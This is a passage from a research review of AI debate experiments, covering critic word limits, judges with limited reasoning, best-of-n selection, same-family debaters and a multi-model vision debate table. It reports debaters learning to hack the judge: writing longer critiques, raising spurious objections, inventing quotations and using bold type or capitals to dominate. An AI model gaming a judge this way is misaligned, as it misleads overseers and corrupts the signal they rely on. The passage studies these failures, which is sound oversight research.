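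None of this worked until the researchers limited how much Bob could write. In early runs without a word limit, his critiques grew longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to believe whoever wrote more. The researchers then set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs and deducted points for exceeding them. Accuracy changed in a similar way under all three limits, although at 150 words Bob became more aggressive, started using bold type and sometimes dominated.

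Some mistakes take more than 150 words to explain, so under the word limit a critic who has found one may not be able to make a weaker judge see it. Kenton and colleagues think that models trained by debate will probably learn to hack the judge by default, and they regard the word limit as a stopgap. It counters one known bias of one judge, and the experiment does not show that it would counter others.

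They also weakened the judge further by removing its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than fifty words. This judge was most reliable when it saw a solution, a critique and Alice's rebuttal, less reliable without the rebuttal, and least reliable with the solution alone. The rebuttal had made no difference to the ordinary judge, which agrees with what Elasky and colleagues found. Extra speeches may therefore help only when the judge cannot work through the problem itself. The speeches were still poor, since Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution and Alice replied in capitals.

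At about the same time, another group trained debaters on easier mathematics. The proposer's answers improved there too, but the judge got worse because the critic learned to mislead it with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference to the other group's starting model, which could already solve most of the problems, so that group cut its reasoning short. The tight limit that Kenton and colleagues set on critiques may be another reason, given how their critic behaved without one.

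It is also unclear whether Bob needs to train at all. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* imitated training by generating 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then favouring those that did best with the judge. On programming problems, picking the solutions the judge liked most lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed this, but picking the critiques that did best with the judge gained almost nothing over using ordinary ones. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, however, Alice did no better with critics that had not trained alongside her than with no critic.

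The two findings may be compatible. Selecting among 50 attempts can find only tricks that the model already produces occasionally. Long training can develop new tricks, which a fixed critic will not learn to counter. Arcadia Alignment used 28 problems in its main tests and describes its result on this point as inconclusive.

### When the critic is a copy

In nearly all these experiments, both debaters were the same model. Elasky and colleagues used one model as proposer and critic, Carro and colleagues used two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and Kenton and colleagues trained a single set of weights to play both parts. A critic that shares the proposer's mistake will not object to it, so the judge sees two strong models agree on a wrong answer. That could mislead the judge more than one model's answer would, especially if the judge belongs to the same model family.

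There are hints of this in the transcripts. The critics studied by Elasky and colleagues erred mostly by endorsing wrong solutions, not by inventing faults in right ones. On the grid puzzles, the judges erred mostly by adopting the proposer's way of seeing the problem. This is about the closest judged debates have come to a mental set, in this case one passed between models. But any reader can easily overlook a subtle mistake. To show that shared habits were responsible, the researchers would have to give the same wrong solutions to an equally able critic from another model family. When a commenter suggested mixing families, the researchers said they would try it and expected to find that critics and judges from the same family share blind spots. The updated post still has only same-family pairings.

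One result from Kenton and colleagues counts against a severe blind spot, at least in mathematics. They trained Bob separately, with the true answers, to classify solutions written by Gemini 2.5 Flash as right or wrong. Bob learned to do this reasonably well, even though the solutions came from a similar model. When they rewarded Bob for persuading the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly. In that setting, convincing the judge that there was a mistake was harder than finding it, and a more varied set of debaters would not obviously help to convince the judge.

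Tests with different models as debaters are rare. Adhikari and Lapata (2025), in *Debating for Better Reasoning*, ran one with four vision models of about seven billion parameters each. Two models answered a question about a picture. If they disagreed, each defended its answer for two rounds to a judge that could read text but not see the picture. The judge also received a written description of the picture from each debater. In consultancy, the judge questioned one model and had only that model's description.

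| Accuracy where models disagreed (%) | Model alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B-O | 30.7 | 46.5 | 59.3 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 37.7 | 51.7 | 58.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 45.2 | 55.3 | 58.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55.0 | 59.9 | 60.5 |

Each row averages over the disputes that one model had with the other three. Debate did best in every row, by a wide margin for the weakest model and by less than a point over consultancy for the strongest. Adhikari and Lapata report no debates between copies of one model, so their results don't show how much of this came from using different models. Debate also had an information advantage before any arguing began, because two descriptions of a picture give a blind judge more information than one. Mixing models also carries a risk, since results got worse where two debaters differed greatly in accuracy, as Molmo-7B-O and Qwen2.5-VL did on one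 benchmark. A weak partner had the same effect in ColMAD.

No published experiment seems to have tried different reasoning methods on debaters who argue before a separate judge. Elasky and colleagues came closest by including coaching in their prompts, such as solving the problem before looking at the proposer's answer, or listing difficult cases and working through them one at a time. They wanted to get sound critiques and verdicts, not to compare methods.

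A critic modelled on DMAD would have to use a different method from the proposer. If the proposer had reasoned in words, the critic might write and run a program. Going by Elasky and colleagues' findings, this would help only if it made the critic better than the judge at recognising wrong answers. It would also repeat a problem with DMAD's mathematics results, where one agent could run programs and the others could not. A fair test would let the judge run programs too, and then see whether the critic still helped.
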